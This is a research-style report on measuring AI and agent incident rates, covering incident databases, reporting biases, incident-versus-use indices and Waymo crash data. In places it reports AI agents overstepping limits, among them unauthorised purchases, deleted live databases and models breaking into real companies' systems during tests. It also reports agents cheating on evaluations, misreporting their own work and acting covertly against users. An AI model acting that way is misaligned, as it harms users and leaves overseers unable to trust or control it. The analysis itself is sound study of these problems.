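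Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of AI, gives the database's totals as 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, a rise of 55 per cent. These totals can change because editors keep adding incidents to past years. TechRound (2026) reported an earlier tally of 346 for 2025, of which 179 involved deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio. Because deepfakes made up more than half of that tally, we can infer little from the 55 per cent rise about what agents are doing.

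The count also depends on a small group of people. Mengesha and colleagues report that 123 named contributors had made 84 per cent of the database's 5,866 submissions, mostly by passing on articles they happened to read. A few keen volunteers could noticeably change the total. The editors added 101 incidents between August and October 2025 (Atherton 2025, *AI Incident Roundup*) and 148 between May and July 2026 (a later roundup). Incidents are counted in these figures by the date the editors created the record, which may be months or years after the incident happened.

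Atherton and McGregor expect the database to overrepresent wealthy countries, prominent companies, spectacular events and English-language reporting. They also warn that it may miss harm inside private organisations. That gap is especially serious for agents, because businesses use them on internal systems that outsiders never see.

### Accidents, attacks and tests

The database's editors apply an agent label when an AI system has carried out several consequential steps using tools or delegated authority, not merely when a company calls its product an "agent". The October 2026 guide added this label to an expanded list of standard terms, but it doesn't require editors to research and label old records. A rise in labelled incidents could therefore come partly from better labelling.

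The records under AI Incident Database's *AI agent systems* cover very different problems:

- **Accidents.** OpenAI's Operator agent reportedly made a $31.43 purchase without its user's authorisation, and a coding agent from the software company Replit reportedly deleted a customer's live database.
- **Attacks.** A Chinese state-linked group reportedly used Anthropic's Claude Code to spy on about 30 targets.
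- **Tests that went wrong.** During a security evaluation, an Anthropic model reportedly broke into a real company whose web address matched that of a fictional target.

Each kind of incident needs its own measure of exposure. The number of accidents depends on how many tasks people delegate, but the number of attacks depends on how many criminals and spies use agents and how often they try. Dividing the total number of records by the number of agent tasks would give a rate that doesn't describe any one kind of incident.

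The records also differ greatly in severity. The $31.43 purchase is one record, and so is a reportedly $6.34 billion breach of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, in which hackers used an internal AI tool. The spying campaign is also a single record, although it had 30 targets. Atherton and McGregor tell editors not to create separate records for every post, transaction or target in a campaign. This keeps the archive usable, but incidents could become ten times as harmful without any change in the count.

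One episode sometimes produces several records. Editors can list a campaign and also list one of its attacks separately if that attack is well documented and useful to find on its own. The number of records is therefore not a count of victims or a strict count of separate operations.

### The OECD monitor

The OECD's monitor works without volunteers, using language models to sort groups of news articles into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models follow the definitions in OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. Because the monitor is automated and works in many languages, it finds far more incidents than the AI Incident Database. According to Stanford HAI, the monitor's monthly total peaked at 435 incidents in January 2026, more than that database recorded in all of 2025.

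The OECD's monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards when Mengesha and colleagues examined it in 2026. By mid-September it listed about 17,600 entries, though another page of the monitor put the total at about 17,000 that month. Some of these entries describe no particular harmful event. One covers a warning from China's minister of state security about AI-driven threats, and another covers a study in which AI agents developed their own shorthand in a simulated environment.

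The monitor can also count the same event more than once. It groups articles published within four days of one another, so a lawsuit reported a week after an accident may become a new entry. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for their study of chatbots and self-harm and found 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles, one case was left for 2024 and three for 2025, so a nearly tenfold increase became a threefold one based on four cases.

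### The Agent Incident Registry

The Agent Incident Registry is the only one of the three databases devoted to agents. Its compilers found 602 candidate events and merged the duplicates. *The Agent Incident Registry* separates the remaining records by how each event became public and whether it harmed anyone:

| How the event became public | Records | Records with actual harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
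| Attack or attempted attack in real use | 110 | 92 |
| Failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Security flaw or threat disclosed responsibly | 199 | 2 |
| Researchers' demonstration | 86 | 3 |
| **Total** | **487** | **184** |

More than half the records (285) are disclosures or demonstrations, and only five of those involved actual harm. A productive year for security researchers would make the registry grow quickly even if no agent hurt anyone.

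Agents caused only some of the 184 harmful events. In others, the AI system was attacked or a person acted on its output. Some of the systems that acted on their own were vehicles or robots without generative AI. Only 81 records describe a generative AI agent that took the action itself and caused actual harm. Using the registry's total as the number of times such agents caused harm would overstate that number sixfold.

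The mix of record types can create patterns that have little to do with danger. Among records in which a generative AI agent acted, 8 per cent of those about simple assistants involved actual harm, compared with 54 per cent of those about fully autonomous agents. However, 76 of the 83 records about assistants are disclosures or demonstrations, which almost never involve harm. When the compilers gave each group in the full registry the same mix of record types, the shares were 42 per cent for assistants and 45 per cent for fully autonomous agents. Autonomy may still raise the risk of harm, but this can't be determined from the registry.

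One independent research website supplied 75 of the 336 records in which a generative AI agent acted. Excluding that site raises the share of records with actual harm from 24 to 31 per cent, and excluding the ten largest sources raises it to 40 per cent. The compilers disclose a conflict of interest, since their employer sells security products for agents. They also say that the registry cannot be used to estimate failure rates.

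The registry is more useful for finding out what can go wrong. InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 tests for agents, covers only cases in which an attacker plants instructions, but 87 of the registry's 184 harmful events involved no attacker. A developer who relied on InjecAgent alone would miss failures such as an agent deleting files unprompted.

### METR's list

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* (2026) lists 44 cases in which an agent deliberately acted against its user's intention. A case can be listed even if it harmed nobody, so many of the 44 would not count as incidents under the OECD's definition.

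METR took 18 cases from its own tests of what models can do. It had found more than 100 solutions it judged to be cheating, but included only those it considered most interesting. Another 24 cases came from public documents, and companies shared the last two anonymously. METR left out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour.

Of the 24 public cases, 21 came from Anthropic's reports on its own models and the other three from an OpenAI blog post. The split probably reflects how much detail each company publishes, and it doesn't show whose agents behave worst. METR also can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies failed to report or never noticed.

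### How the reporting rate changes

Mengesha and colleagues describe six stages that an incident must pass through to enter a database. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise that AI was involved, make a record and disclose it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the event has to meet its rules for inclusion.

Even well-equipped companies can be slow at the first two stages. During an internal test in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI took at least a week to realise that its own models were responsible, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. A small business that finds some files missing may never connect the loss to an agent.

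News coverage of agents raises the share of incidents that get reported, because victims are more likely to suspect an agent and journalists are more likely to publish the story. As a type of failure becomes common, such as agents deleting databases, each new case is less newsworthy and so less likely to be reported. The AI Incident Database's rules may lower the count further, since editors can file a repeat of a known failure as a "variant" instead of creating a new incident. The OECD observes that AI incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news, so both effects may already be occurring.

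Companies also have reasons not to report incidents. A public report can attract lawsuits, worry customers and help attackers, and a company that reports none appears to have a better record. Ezell and colleagues note that current databases rely on voluntary reports and usually lack sensitive details, such as an agent's reasoning. Without these details, outsiders may be unable to tell whether an agent caused the harm.

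Surveys can capture some incidents that never make the news. In a survey by Stanford HAI and McKinsey, 8 per cent of organisations reported AI incidents in 2024, and the same share did in 2025. Among those that did, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30 to 50 per cent. This suggests that incidents became more frequent at affected organisations but no more widespread, though managers can only report incidents they know about.

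Because the reporting rate is the product of six pass rates, a small change at every stage can change it substantially. Suppose agents cause 100,000 incidents in each of two years while the number of tasks doubles. At each stage, 40 per cent of the remaining incidents pass in the first year and 45 per cent in the second. About 410 incidents are then reported in the first year and 830 in the second, so the reported rate per task is almost unchanged even though the true rate has halved.

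| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks | 100 million | 200 million | +100% |
| True incidents | 100,000 | 100,000 | 0% |
| Reporting rate | 0.41% | 0.83% | +103% |
| Recorded incidents | 410 | 830 | +103% |
| True incidents per million tasks | 1,000 | 500 | −50% |
| Recorded incidents per million tasks | 4.10 | 4.15 | +1% |

Each task has become twice as safe, but the recorded rate shows no improvement. The same error affects the elasticity. If true incidents grow in proportion to use^b and the reporting rate in proportion to use^c, then:

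**recorded incidents = constant × use^(b + c)**

In the example, b is 0 and c is about 1, so recorded incidents seem to grow in proportion to use. A falling reporting rate makes incidents seem to grow more slowly than they do. If the rate fell by 37 per cent each time use doubled, c would be −2/3. Incidents would then appear to have an elasticity of one third even if agents never became safer (b = 1), the same elasticity as in Smeed's law for a fixed population.

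While agents are new, public attention probably increases the share of incidents that get recorded. Once agents are ordinary, that share may fall because incidents seem routine. Recorded incidents would then grow faster than actual incidents at first and more slowly later, and a forecaster could mistake the loss of public interest for an improvement in safety.

### Why exposure is harder to find than harm

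Mengesha and colleagues sort the evidence for harm and exposure into four tiers:

1. **Direct measurement** from an authoritative source, such as official crash filings, which also make it possible to check press counts for driverless cars.
2. **Combined estimates**, which an analyst builds from several partial sources.
3. **Expert judgement** of a plausible range, when no public figures support even a rough estimate.
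4. **No estimate**, when the experts can't agree or their range spans more than a factor of 100.

An incident rate divides a count of incidents by a measure of exposure, and it is only as reliable as the weaker of the two. For most AI harms, the weaker is likely to be exposure. Victims complain, sue or talk to journalists, and each confirmed case raises the minimum possible total of incidents. Successful use, such as an agent booking the right hotel, rarely leaves a public trace, and the fullest record of it is in company logs.

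Suppose we want to know how often coding agents destroy a company's live data. Besides the Replit case, the AI Incident Database lists reported deletions at DataTalks.Club, which runs online courses, and at a company called PocketOS. If the reports are accurate, this has happened at least three times. To calculate a rate, we'd need the number of tasks in which an agent had permission to delete live data. The number of people who use coding agents is a poor substitute, because many of them presumably never grant that permission.

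Exposure to deliberate attacks is even harder to estimate because failed attacks usually go unreported. Mengesha and colleagues tried to classify the trends in AI-assisted cyberattacks and deepfake scams but concluded that the data didn't allow it. They could classify the trend in voice-cloning fraud only by using a broad population as the measure of exposure, although the relevant measure is the number of people the fraudsters targeted.

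Tier 2 estimates can still leave a trend unclear. For their estimate of harmful chatbot conversations, Mengesha and colleagues assumed that each year's harm figure could be off by a factor of two and each year's exposure figure by a factor of 1.5. If these errors are independent, the change in the rate from one year to the next is uncertain by a factor of about three in either direction, so we couldn't tell whether the rate had halved or stayed the same. The uncertainty is smaller if the same errors affect both years.

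### What reporting laws will add

Few laws require companies to report AI incidents. The European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide or use "high-risk" AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. Developers of general-purpose models classified under the Act as posing a systemic risk must report to the EU's AI Office instead. Mengesha and colleagues point out that nobody is required to combine or publish these reports, and that the definition of a serious incident leaves out many harms most people would consider serious.

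An EU amendment has also delayed part of this system by postponing the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

In the United States, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires only a handful of developers of the most advanced models to report catastrophic harm, security breaches and losses of control over a model. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act will impose similarly narrow duties from January 2027. Neither law requires public disclosure. If an agent wasted $200 of a customer's money, the loss would be far below the threshold for catastrophic harm, even if the same mistake happened to thousands of people. Mengesha and colleagues found no other jurisdiction with AI-specific reporting rules as of May 2026.

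These laws are unlikely to supply a public denominator, because they require companies to report particular events, not to publish how many tasks their agents complete. The EU's separate rules on monitoring AI systems after release come closer, since they require providers to collect and analyse data on systems in use. But they don't specify a method of analysis, so two companies could measure exposure in units that can't be compared. Regulators may learn about more incidents without being able to calculate a rate. Developers with complete usage logs could calculate one but keep it private.

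## Are AI incidents growing more slowly than use?

Recorded AI incidents have grown more slowly than AI use since 2023. In the broadest comparison, incidents nearly quadrupled in two years while use grew about nineteenfold. However, most of the data describe chatbots rather than agents, and public records may be missing a growing share of incidents. In the only comparison where both figures come from the same company, incidents grew almost as fast as use.

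### An index of incidents and use

The broadest comparison is in an appendix to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*. The lead author, Cristian Trout, works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance and so has an interest in showing that the risk is insurable. The aim was to find an AI equivalent of road deaths per mile driven. Nobody publishes a total for either incidents or use, so the appendix combines four series for incidents and five for use:

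| Series | What it counts | Main gap or problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Incidents** | | |
| AI Incident Database | Public incidents involving generative or advanced AI | Depends on press coverage |
| OpenAI | Notices and moderation actions under an EU law, and child abuse material reported to a US clearing house | EU figures start in 2024 |
| Anthropic | Banned accounts, and child abuse material reported to the same clearing house | No bans data and no reports for 2023 |
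| Lawsuits | 173 suits over generative or advanced AI, filed in 2023–25 | Mostly American |
| **Use** | | |
| ChatGPT users | Weekly users | Says little about how much each person uses it |
| Gemini users | Monthly users of Google's chatbot | Same problem |
| ChatGPT messages | Messages sent per day | Starts in 2024 |
| Tokens | Total tokens that AI models process | Long reasoning inflates it |
| Business spending | Yearly spending on access to AI models | Leaves out firms' in-house models |

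Each series is scaled to equal 1 in 2023, and each index is the average of its series. Business spending is given double weight to balance four measures that mostly reflect consumers.

By 2025 the incident index had reached 3.77 and the use index 19.26, so incidents per unit of use had fallen by 80 per cent since 2023. By the break-even rule, the rate would have had to fall by 95 per cent to keep the number of incidents steady.

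The appendix repeats the calculation with one or two of the nine series left out. Whichever single series is omitted, the ratio still ends between 11.2 and 30.9 per cent of its 2023 level. The ratio also falls clearly for 35 of the 36 possible pairs of omitted series.

The exception leaves out both the AI Incident Database and the lawsuits, leaving only OpenAI's and Anthropic's disclosures. The incident index then rises to 145.8 instead of 3.77. The appendix attributes this extreme number to missing figures for 2023, which is a reasonable explanation. Even so, the exception shows how much the result depends on press reports and court filings. If both miss a growing share of incidents, leaving out one of them won't reveal the problem.

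Some of the published figures also don't follow from the method as described. Removing one of four equally weighted series can raise their average by at most a third. Removing the AI Incident Database should therefore raise the incident index from 3.77 to no more than 5.03, but the appendix gives 5.94. Removing ChatGPT users should raise the use index to about 24 at most, but the appendix gives 33.58. The most likely cause is some adjustment for series with no 2023 figures. These discrepancies don't reverse the direction of the result, but the 80 per cent figure is rough.

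### From growth to elasticity

The appendix reports growth, not elasticities, but we can calculate those from its figures:

| Incidents | Use | Period | Growth in incidents | Growth in use | Elasticity (our calculation) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Incident index | Use index | 2023–25 | 3.8-fold | 19.3-fold | 0.45 |
| AI Incident Database | Business spending | 2023–25 | 2.2-fold | 25-fold | 0.24 |
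| Lawsuits | Business spending | 2023–25 | 3.0-fold | 25-fold | 0.34 |
| OpenAI's notices, actions and reports | ChatGPT messages | 2024–25 | 5.1-fold | 5.8-fold | 0.93 |

Each time use doubles, incidents rise by about 36 per cent if the elasticity is 0.45 and by about 90 per cent if it is 0.93. The index's elasticity ranges from 0.32 to 0.60 depending on which single series is left out.

The figure for lawsuits is almost exactly Smeed's one third, but there is no reason to think the match is meaningful, because Smeed compared countries in a single year and this figure follows one total over two years.

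OpenAI's elasticity is so much higher than the others because its incident count grew much faster. It grew fivefold in 2025, while the AI Incident Database's total for all AI rose by 55 per cent. The use measures grew at similar rates, with business spending up about fivefold a year and ChatGPT messages up 5.8-fold in one year, so they don't explain the difference. Measured against the growth in ChatGPT messages, the database's 55 per cent rise gives an elasticity of 0.25.

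### Why OpenAI's figures barely fall

Some of the apparent safety gain in the press and court series could reflect how many cases people have time to record. Journalists, volunteer editors and lawyers can't handle five times as many cases every year, whereas moderation software can check every message, so its count can grow with traffic.

The appendix offers a different explanation. A company that invests in detection finds more violations, so its count can grow as fast as use even if each message has become less harmful. This is plausible, but the published data can't confirm it.

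OpenAI's series also mostly counts what users do. If the same share of messages breaks the rules each year, moderation actions will grow in proportion to messages, even if the model becomes more reliable. A better model might refuse more of these requests, but the company could still record each attempt.

The counting rules add noise to the moderation figures. According to OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, one piece of content can lead to several recorded actions, and warnings to users also count as actions. OpenAI cautions that changes in its products, policies or methods can also affect the figures from year to year. The moderation figures cover only the EU, while the message count is worldwide.

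In 2024 OpenAI withdrew a feature that let search engines find shared chats, and removed the existing links in bulk. These removals made up over 80 per cent of the actions it took on its own initiative that year. The appendix sensibly excludes them because they reflect a change of policy rather than a surge in violations. If they were included, OpenAI's actions taken on its own initiative would have grown less than a fifth as much.

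The result also depends on whether use is measured in messages or weekly users. Mengesha and colleagues cite 140 million weekly ChatGPT users in January 2024, 300 million in January 2025 and about 850 million in December 2025. If growth was steady within each year, the average for 2025 was about 2.6 times the average for 2024. On that estimate, OpenAI's series fell by 12 per cent per message but roughly doubled per weekly user, which implies an elasticity of about 1.7 with respect to weekly users.

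More recent figures suggest that reported child abuse material per user fell modestly. OpenAI's *Report on Child Safety Reporting* lists 74,559 pieces of content for the first half of 2025, and its *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,226 for the first half of 2026, a rise of 69 per cent. On the same assumption of steady growth, ChatGPT averaged about 425 million weekly users in the first half of 2025. If it stayed at its December 2025 level of 850 million through the first half of 2026, the number of users doubled and reported content per user fell by about 15 per cent. OpenAI may report the same image more than once, so these counts are a weak measure even of misuse.

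### What the index cannot show

Three yearly data points are too few to establish a trend, and they end in 2025, before people began using personal agents such as Muse and Dots. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* says its data are too noisy and cover too short a period for strong conclusions.

The index mostly describes chatbots. Four of its five series on use are weighted towards consumers, and most of the incidents it counts involve consumers. An incident in which an agent corrupts a company's accounts would rarely appear in any of the incident series.

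The incident series also mix harms with misuse that a company blocked. A banned account may mean that someone did damage, or that Anthropic stopped them in time. The appendix argues that including blocked misuse makes the estimated fall conservative, because it inflates the incident count. That holds only if blocked misuse makes up a growing share of the count, since a constant share wouldn't change the growth rate.

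Some of the lawsuits have little to do with how often AI fails. The appendix keeps suits that mention well-known training datasets, and it includes a Canadian copyright claim by newspapers against OpenAI. A dispute over a model's training data doesn't become more likely each time somebody uses the model.

The measures of use grow at very different speeds, so the estimated fall in the incident rate depends on the measure used. Database incidents per dollar of business spending fell by 91 per cent. The fall per weekly ChatGPT user would be roughly 64 per cent, because the number of users grew only about sixfold between January 2024 and December 2025. The token series has another problem, because Google's total includes the AI it builds into ordinary searches.

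Under-reporting could account for much of the remaining fall. According to the appendix, declining press interest in routine failures probably outweighs the extra attention AI receives. If database incidents actually grew as fast as business spending, the reporting rate must have dropped by 91 per cent in two years, which seems unlikely. But if the rate halved, the elasticity would be 0.46 instead of 0.24.

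Recorded incidents per use seem to have fallen a lot, and true incidents per use probably fell by less. The index doesn't measure whether individual incidents became more harmful.

### Agent and chatbot rates from 2026

Some researchers now measure rates directly in records of real use. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 20,574 sessions between developers and coding agents. They used a language model to find episodes in which an agent departed from what the developer had asked for or meant, and the developer objected. They kept 16,118 episodes. Human reviewers checked a sample of these and judged 93 per cent of the sample to be genuine.

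Most of these episodes only wasted effort or damaged trust. The language model classed 1,372 as damaging code or another system, including 11 in which the damage was hard to reverse. That is about 67 damaging episodes per 1,000 sessions, and about one hard-to-reverse episode per 1,900 sessions. These are among the few public rates for agents in real use. They are rough, because the model matched the experts' severity rating in only 64 per cent of the cases the experts checked. The developers had also chosen to make their logs public, so their sessions may not be typical.

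Between February 2025 and April 2026, the rate of episodes fell by about 12 per 100 user messages, according to a fitted line. Part of this drop came from a change in the tools people used. Agents inside code editors had 13.2 episodes per 100 messages, while agents run from a command line had 5.1, and the command-line sessions came mostly from later months. Even a complete switch from editors to the command line would have lowered the rate by only about 8 per 100, so something else must have improved too.

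A falling rate per message may overstate the improvement per task, because command-line users tend to assign more work in each message. Faulty code also became a smaller share of the problems, while agents breaking explicit instructions or misreporting their own work became a larger share. The method counts only problems that the developer noticed and objected to. If developers increasingly accept an agent's false claim that a task is finished, the measured rate will understate the true one.

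Evidence from social media suggests the opposite. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) searched posts on X for screenshots or transcripts of AI systems that seemed to act covertly or against their users' intentions. A language model scored the posts and the researchers removed duplicates, leaving 698 incidents over five months. The count rose from 65 in the first month, which began in mid-October 2025, to 319 in the last, which ended in mid-March 2026.

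Incidents grew 4.9-fold, while all posts that seemed to describe such behaviour grew 1.7-fold. The share of these posts that qualified as incidents rose from about 2 to 6 per 1,000. More discussion of misbehaving AI can't explain this increase by itself, but more use of agents might. If use had grown at the index's pace, it would have risen about 1.6-fold in four months, and incidents per use would have tripled. Use of agents may well have grown faster than that, and users may also have become more eager to post screenshots. Because the study compares incidents with the number of posts rather than the amount of agent use, it can't be used to calculate an incident rate.

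At least one kind of potential harm seems to have become more common per conversation. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude chatbot for exchanges that could distort a user's view of reality or lead them to act against their own values. Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations. In a separate set of conversations on which users had given feedback, such exchanges became more common over time. The reasons are uncertain, and the increase may partly reflect who chose to leave feedback. Even so, one kind of harm can become more common per use while others become rarer.

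### Scale or time?

Even perfect yearly counts might not show whether growth in use made AI safer. Suppose use grows at a steady rate g, and the incident rate falls at a steady rate r because developers release better models every year, whatever happens to use:

**use = U₀ × e^(gt)**

**incident rate = R₀ × e^(−rt)**

Here U₀ and R₀ are the starting values and t is time in years. Solving the first equation for t and substituting it into the second gives:

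**incident rate = constant × use^(−r/g)**

This is a power law with an elasticity of b = 1 − r/g, even though use had no effect on safety in the example. For the index, g is about 1.48 a year and r about 0.82, which gives the same 0.45 as before. The data are equally consistent with a rate that falls because use grows and a rate that falls by 56 per cent a year regardless of use.

The two explanations agree about the past but lead to different forecasts as soon as growth changes:

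| Growth in use next year | Change in incidents if scale lowers the rate | Change in incidents if time lowers the rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0% | −56% |
| 2-fold | +36% | −12% |
| 4.4-fold, as in 2023–25 | +94% | +94% |
| 10-fold | +181% | +342% |

If incidents are growing more slowly than use because of scale, they will keep rising as long as use does, but if the cause is time, they will start to fall once use grows less than about 2.3-fold a year.

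The same problem arises with the cost of new technologies. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, compared formulas for predicting the costs of 62 technologies, from transistors to beer. Under Wright's law, costs fall as cumulative production grows, while under a general form of Moore's law they fall by a constant percentage each year. The researchers fitted each formula to early data and used it to predict later costs. Wright's law did best, but Moore's law came close because production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case. The economist Devendra Sahal had shown in 1979 that the two laws are indistinguishable when production grows exponentially.

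Putting both scale and time into one equation doesn't solve this. Nagy and colleagues tried such a formula, proposed by William Nordhaus, but although it fitted past data well, its predictions were so erratic that they dropped it from the comparison. The problem is worse for the AI index because it has only three yearly points. An equation with a constant, an effect of scale and an effect of time has three unknowns, so it can usually fit three points perfectly and still be wrong.

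An elasticity can be misleading. Mengesha and colleagues' yearly estimates of bad chatbot responses to users at risk of suicide or self-harm give an elasticity of 0.46. But the estimated share of bad responses stayed at about 60 per cent until July 2025, even though ChatGPT's weekly users more than doubled in 2024 alone. The share fell to 20 per cent in August, when OpenAI released GPT-5, and to 8 per cent after an update in October. The 60 per cent figure is an assumption, because OpenAI published nothing about earlier models. If it is roughly right, the elasticity mainly reflects when OpenAI released its new models.

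To separate the effects of use and time, we need periods in which use grows unevenly. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) finds that forecasts based on accumulated production can beat time-based forecasts only if production grows unevenly, and that production usually grows smoothly. Wars are an exception, because military orders can surge for reasons unrelated to cost. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) cites a study of military products in the Second World War, which found that experience and the passage of time contributed about equally to falling costs.

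AI developers could run a similar test with their own logs by following one version of an agent as more people use it. If incidents per task of the same kind fell while the model and its safeguards stayed the same, better models could not be the reason. Comparing companies in the same month would hold time fixed, but it would have the same weakness as Smeed's comparison between countries, because the companies that use agents most probably differ in other ways too.

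## What does the record of driverless cars show?

The crash rate of driverless cars has stayed low and roughly constant as their fleets have grown. Waymo had about 0.6 injury crashes per million miles in its first 7 million miles without a driver, and 0.67 in its first 271 million. Human drivers on similar streets have more than five times as many per mile. Waymo's injury crashes have grown roughly in proportion to its miles, an elasticity of about 1 rather than Smeed's one third.

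Driverless cars are the best-measured case of AI acting in public. California has required companies testing them to report crashes since 2014, and the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has required this nationally since 2021. California also collects these companies' test mileage in the state, and Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless miles. So for at least one operator, we have a nearly complete count of crashes and a direct measure of exposure, in miles driven.

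### Press reports and mandatory reports

Abraham and colleagues tested whether press coverage could stand in for mandatory reports. They took 75 autonomous-vehicle incidents from the AI Incident Database, covering July 2014 to February 2025, with an average reporting delay of 170 days. They compared the monthly counts with California's collision reports, which companies must file within ten days.

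Monthly counts of incidents in the press tracked California's collision reports poorly. The correlation between the two series was 0.12, so press counts accounted for less than 2 per cent of the variation in reported collisions. Allowing for a two-month delay raised the correlation only to 0.20, which was not statistically significant. An algorithm that looked for lasting shifts found five in California's reports and three in the press incidents, and only two of them coincided.

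Some of this mismatch arises because the series cover different incidents. The press incidents include Teslas under human supervision and some crashes outside California, while the mandatory reports include minor bumps that no newspaper would cover. But a forecaster who has only press reports faces the same problem.

Abraham and colleagues also divided the number of press incidents by the autonomous miles driven in California from December 2020 to November 2024. The rate declined, and they conclude that more driving, not worse safety, explains the number of incidents. They may be right, but the decline was not statistically significant (p = 0.27), so the data are also consistent with an unchanged rate.

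### Six phases and expert judgement

Because incident data are so patchy, Abraham and colleagues borrow an idea from public health. Instead of estimating an exact rate, they place each type of incident in one of six phases:

1. **No evidenced occurrence.** Nobody has recorded an incident, though some may have gone unnoticed.
2. **Rare occurrence.** Incidents are sporadic and very uncommon relative to use.
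3. **Rapid expansion and unmitigated.** Incidents grow faster than use, and there are no effective controls yet.
4. **Endemic and unmitigated.** The incident rate settles at a persistently high level.
5. **Endemic and mitigated.** Incidents continue, but controls have made them less frequent and less severe.
6. **Rare and mitigated.** Incidents are infrequent and mild because the controls work.

An incident type can also return to an earlier phase if a control stops working. Each phase needs a different response, from early-warning monitoring to mandatory reporting and audits.

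Software couldn't assign the phases reliably. When Abraham and colleagues applied the same rules to both series, the phases matched in 15 per cent of months, compared with 10 per cent expected by chance. In 46 of the 85 months the press series had no incidents at all, whereas California had at least one collision every month. Even in the other 39 months, the phases matched only 13 times. (The dates given for this comparison span 74 months, but the percentages are based on 85.)

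They therefore leave the final judgement to experts, who know where the cars operate and whether anyone can act on a warning. As an example, they read the press reports and picked out three turning points in California: Waymo's first recorded incident in 2016, the arrival of its competitor Cruise in 2022, and Cruise's exit in 2023. They acknowledge that these mark changes in the amount of driverless driving, not in the danger per mile. They also assume that companies rarely make their cars less safe, so that incidents depend mainly on miles driven. This is plausible for an established fleet, but a forecaster testing whether the rate is changing can't assume it.

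### Waymo's injury rate

The first row of this table comes from *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2023), a study by Waymo researchers. The other rows come from successive versions of Waymo's safety page, including the release described in CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025). Each row covers all driverless miles up to its date.

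| Driverless miles | Data to | Injury crashes per million miles, Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7.1 million | October 2023 | 0.6 | 2.80 | −80% |
| 127 million | September 2025 | 0.74 | 3.97 | −81% |
| 170.7 million | December 2025 | 0.71 | 3.90 | −82% |
| 220.6 million | March 2026 | 0.71 | 3.91 | −82% |
| 271.3 million | June 2026 | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

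The count includes any crash in which someone was hurt, whoever was at fault. The current human benchmark uses police reports for passenger vehicles in the same areas, leaves out motorways, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. Waymo adjusts the human figure upwards because police never hear about an estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes. Without that adjustment, the latest benchmark would be about 2.6, and Waymo's rate would be 74 per cent below it instead of 82 per cent.

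An independent study supports the size of the gap. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group funded by insurers, examined about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. According to its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo had 81 per cent fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, and 68 per cent fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates for police-reportable crashes as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

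Part of the advantage may come from empty cars, because their crashes put fewer people at risk. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, analysed federal crash reports from all operators and found that 52 per cent of driverless crashes involved an unoccupied car. Among the more serious crashes, someone was hurt in 28 per cent of those with driverless cars and 66 per cent of those with human drivers. Counting only occupied driverless cars raised the 28 per cent to 44 per cent, which closed about 42 per cent of the gap. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes with an airbag deployment are also 82 per cent less frequent. This is a good reply, but it doesn't show how large the injury gap would be if every car were occupied.

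Waymo's advantage varies widely by type of crash. These are the injury crashes over 271 million miles, beside the number expected from human drivers over the same distance:

| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Front-to-rear | 88 | 169 | −48% |
| Vehicles at intersections | 15 | 404 | −96% |
| Cyclist | 9 | 65 | −86% |
| Motorcycle | 8 | 43 | −82% |
| Pedestrian | 7 | 93 | −93% |
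| Single vehicle | 2 | 72 | −97% |

Almost half of Waymo's crashes are front-to-rear, and in most of them the other driver probably ran into the Waymo. Jang found that in the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit the vehicle in front about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle hit them from behind. Abrupt braking by driverless cars could make this ratio look better than it should. But if other drivers cause most of the remaining crashes, better software can prevent only some of them, which may be one reason the overall rate has hardly changed.

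The earliest figure is also very uncertain. A rate of 0.6 per million miles over 7.1 million miles is only about four crashes, so the true rate could have been anywhere from 0.15 to 1.4. Victor, Kusano and colleagues reported no injuries in Waymo's first million driverless miles in *Safety performance of the waymo rider-only automated driving system*. A fleet with today's injury rate would have about an even chance of driving that far without an injury.

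### Easier roads, better software or changed reporting?

Between September 2025 and June 2026, Waymo's rate fell from 0.74 to 0.67. Because these are running totals, they blur recent changes. But Waymo also publishes miles and rates for each city, from which we can work out the number of crashes and separate the first half of 2026 from everything before it:

| City | Injury crashes to December 2025 | Per million miles | Injury crashes, January–June 2026 | Per million miles |
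| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Los Angeles | 34 | 0.90 | 24 | 0.82 |
| San Francisco | 41 | 0.77 | 14 | 0.48 |
| Phoenix | 40 | 0.58 | 12 | 0.51 |
| Austin | 7 | 0.65 | 4 | 0.39 |
| **Total** | **122** | **0.71** | **54** | **0.59** |

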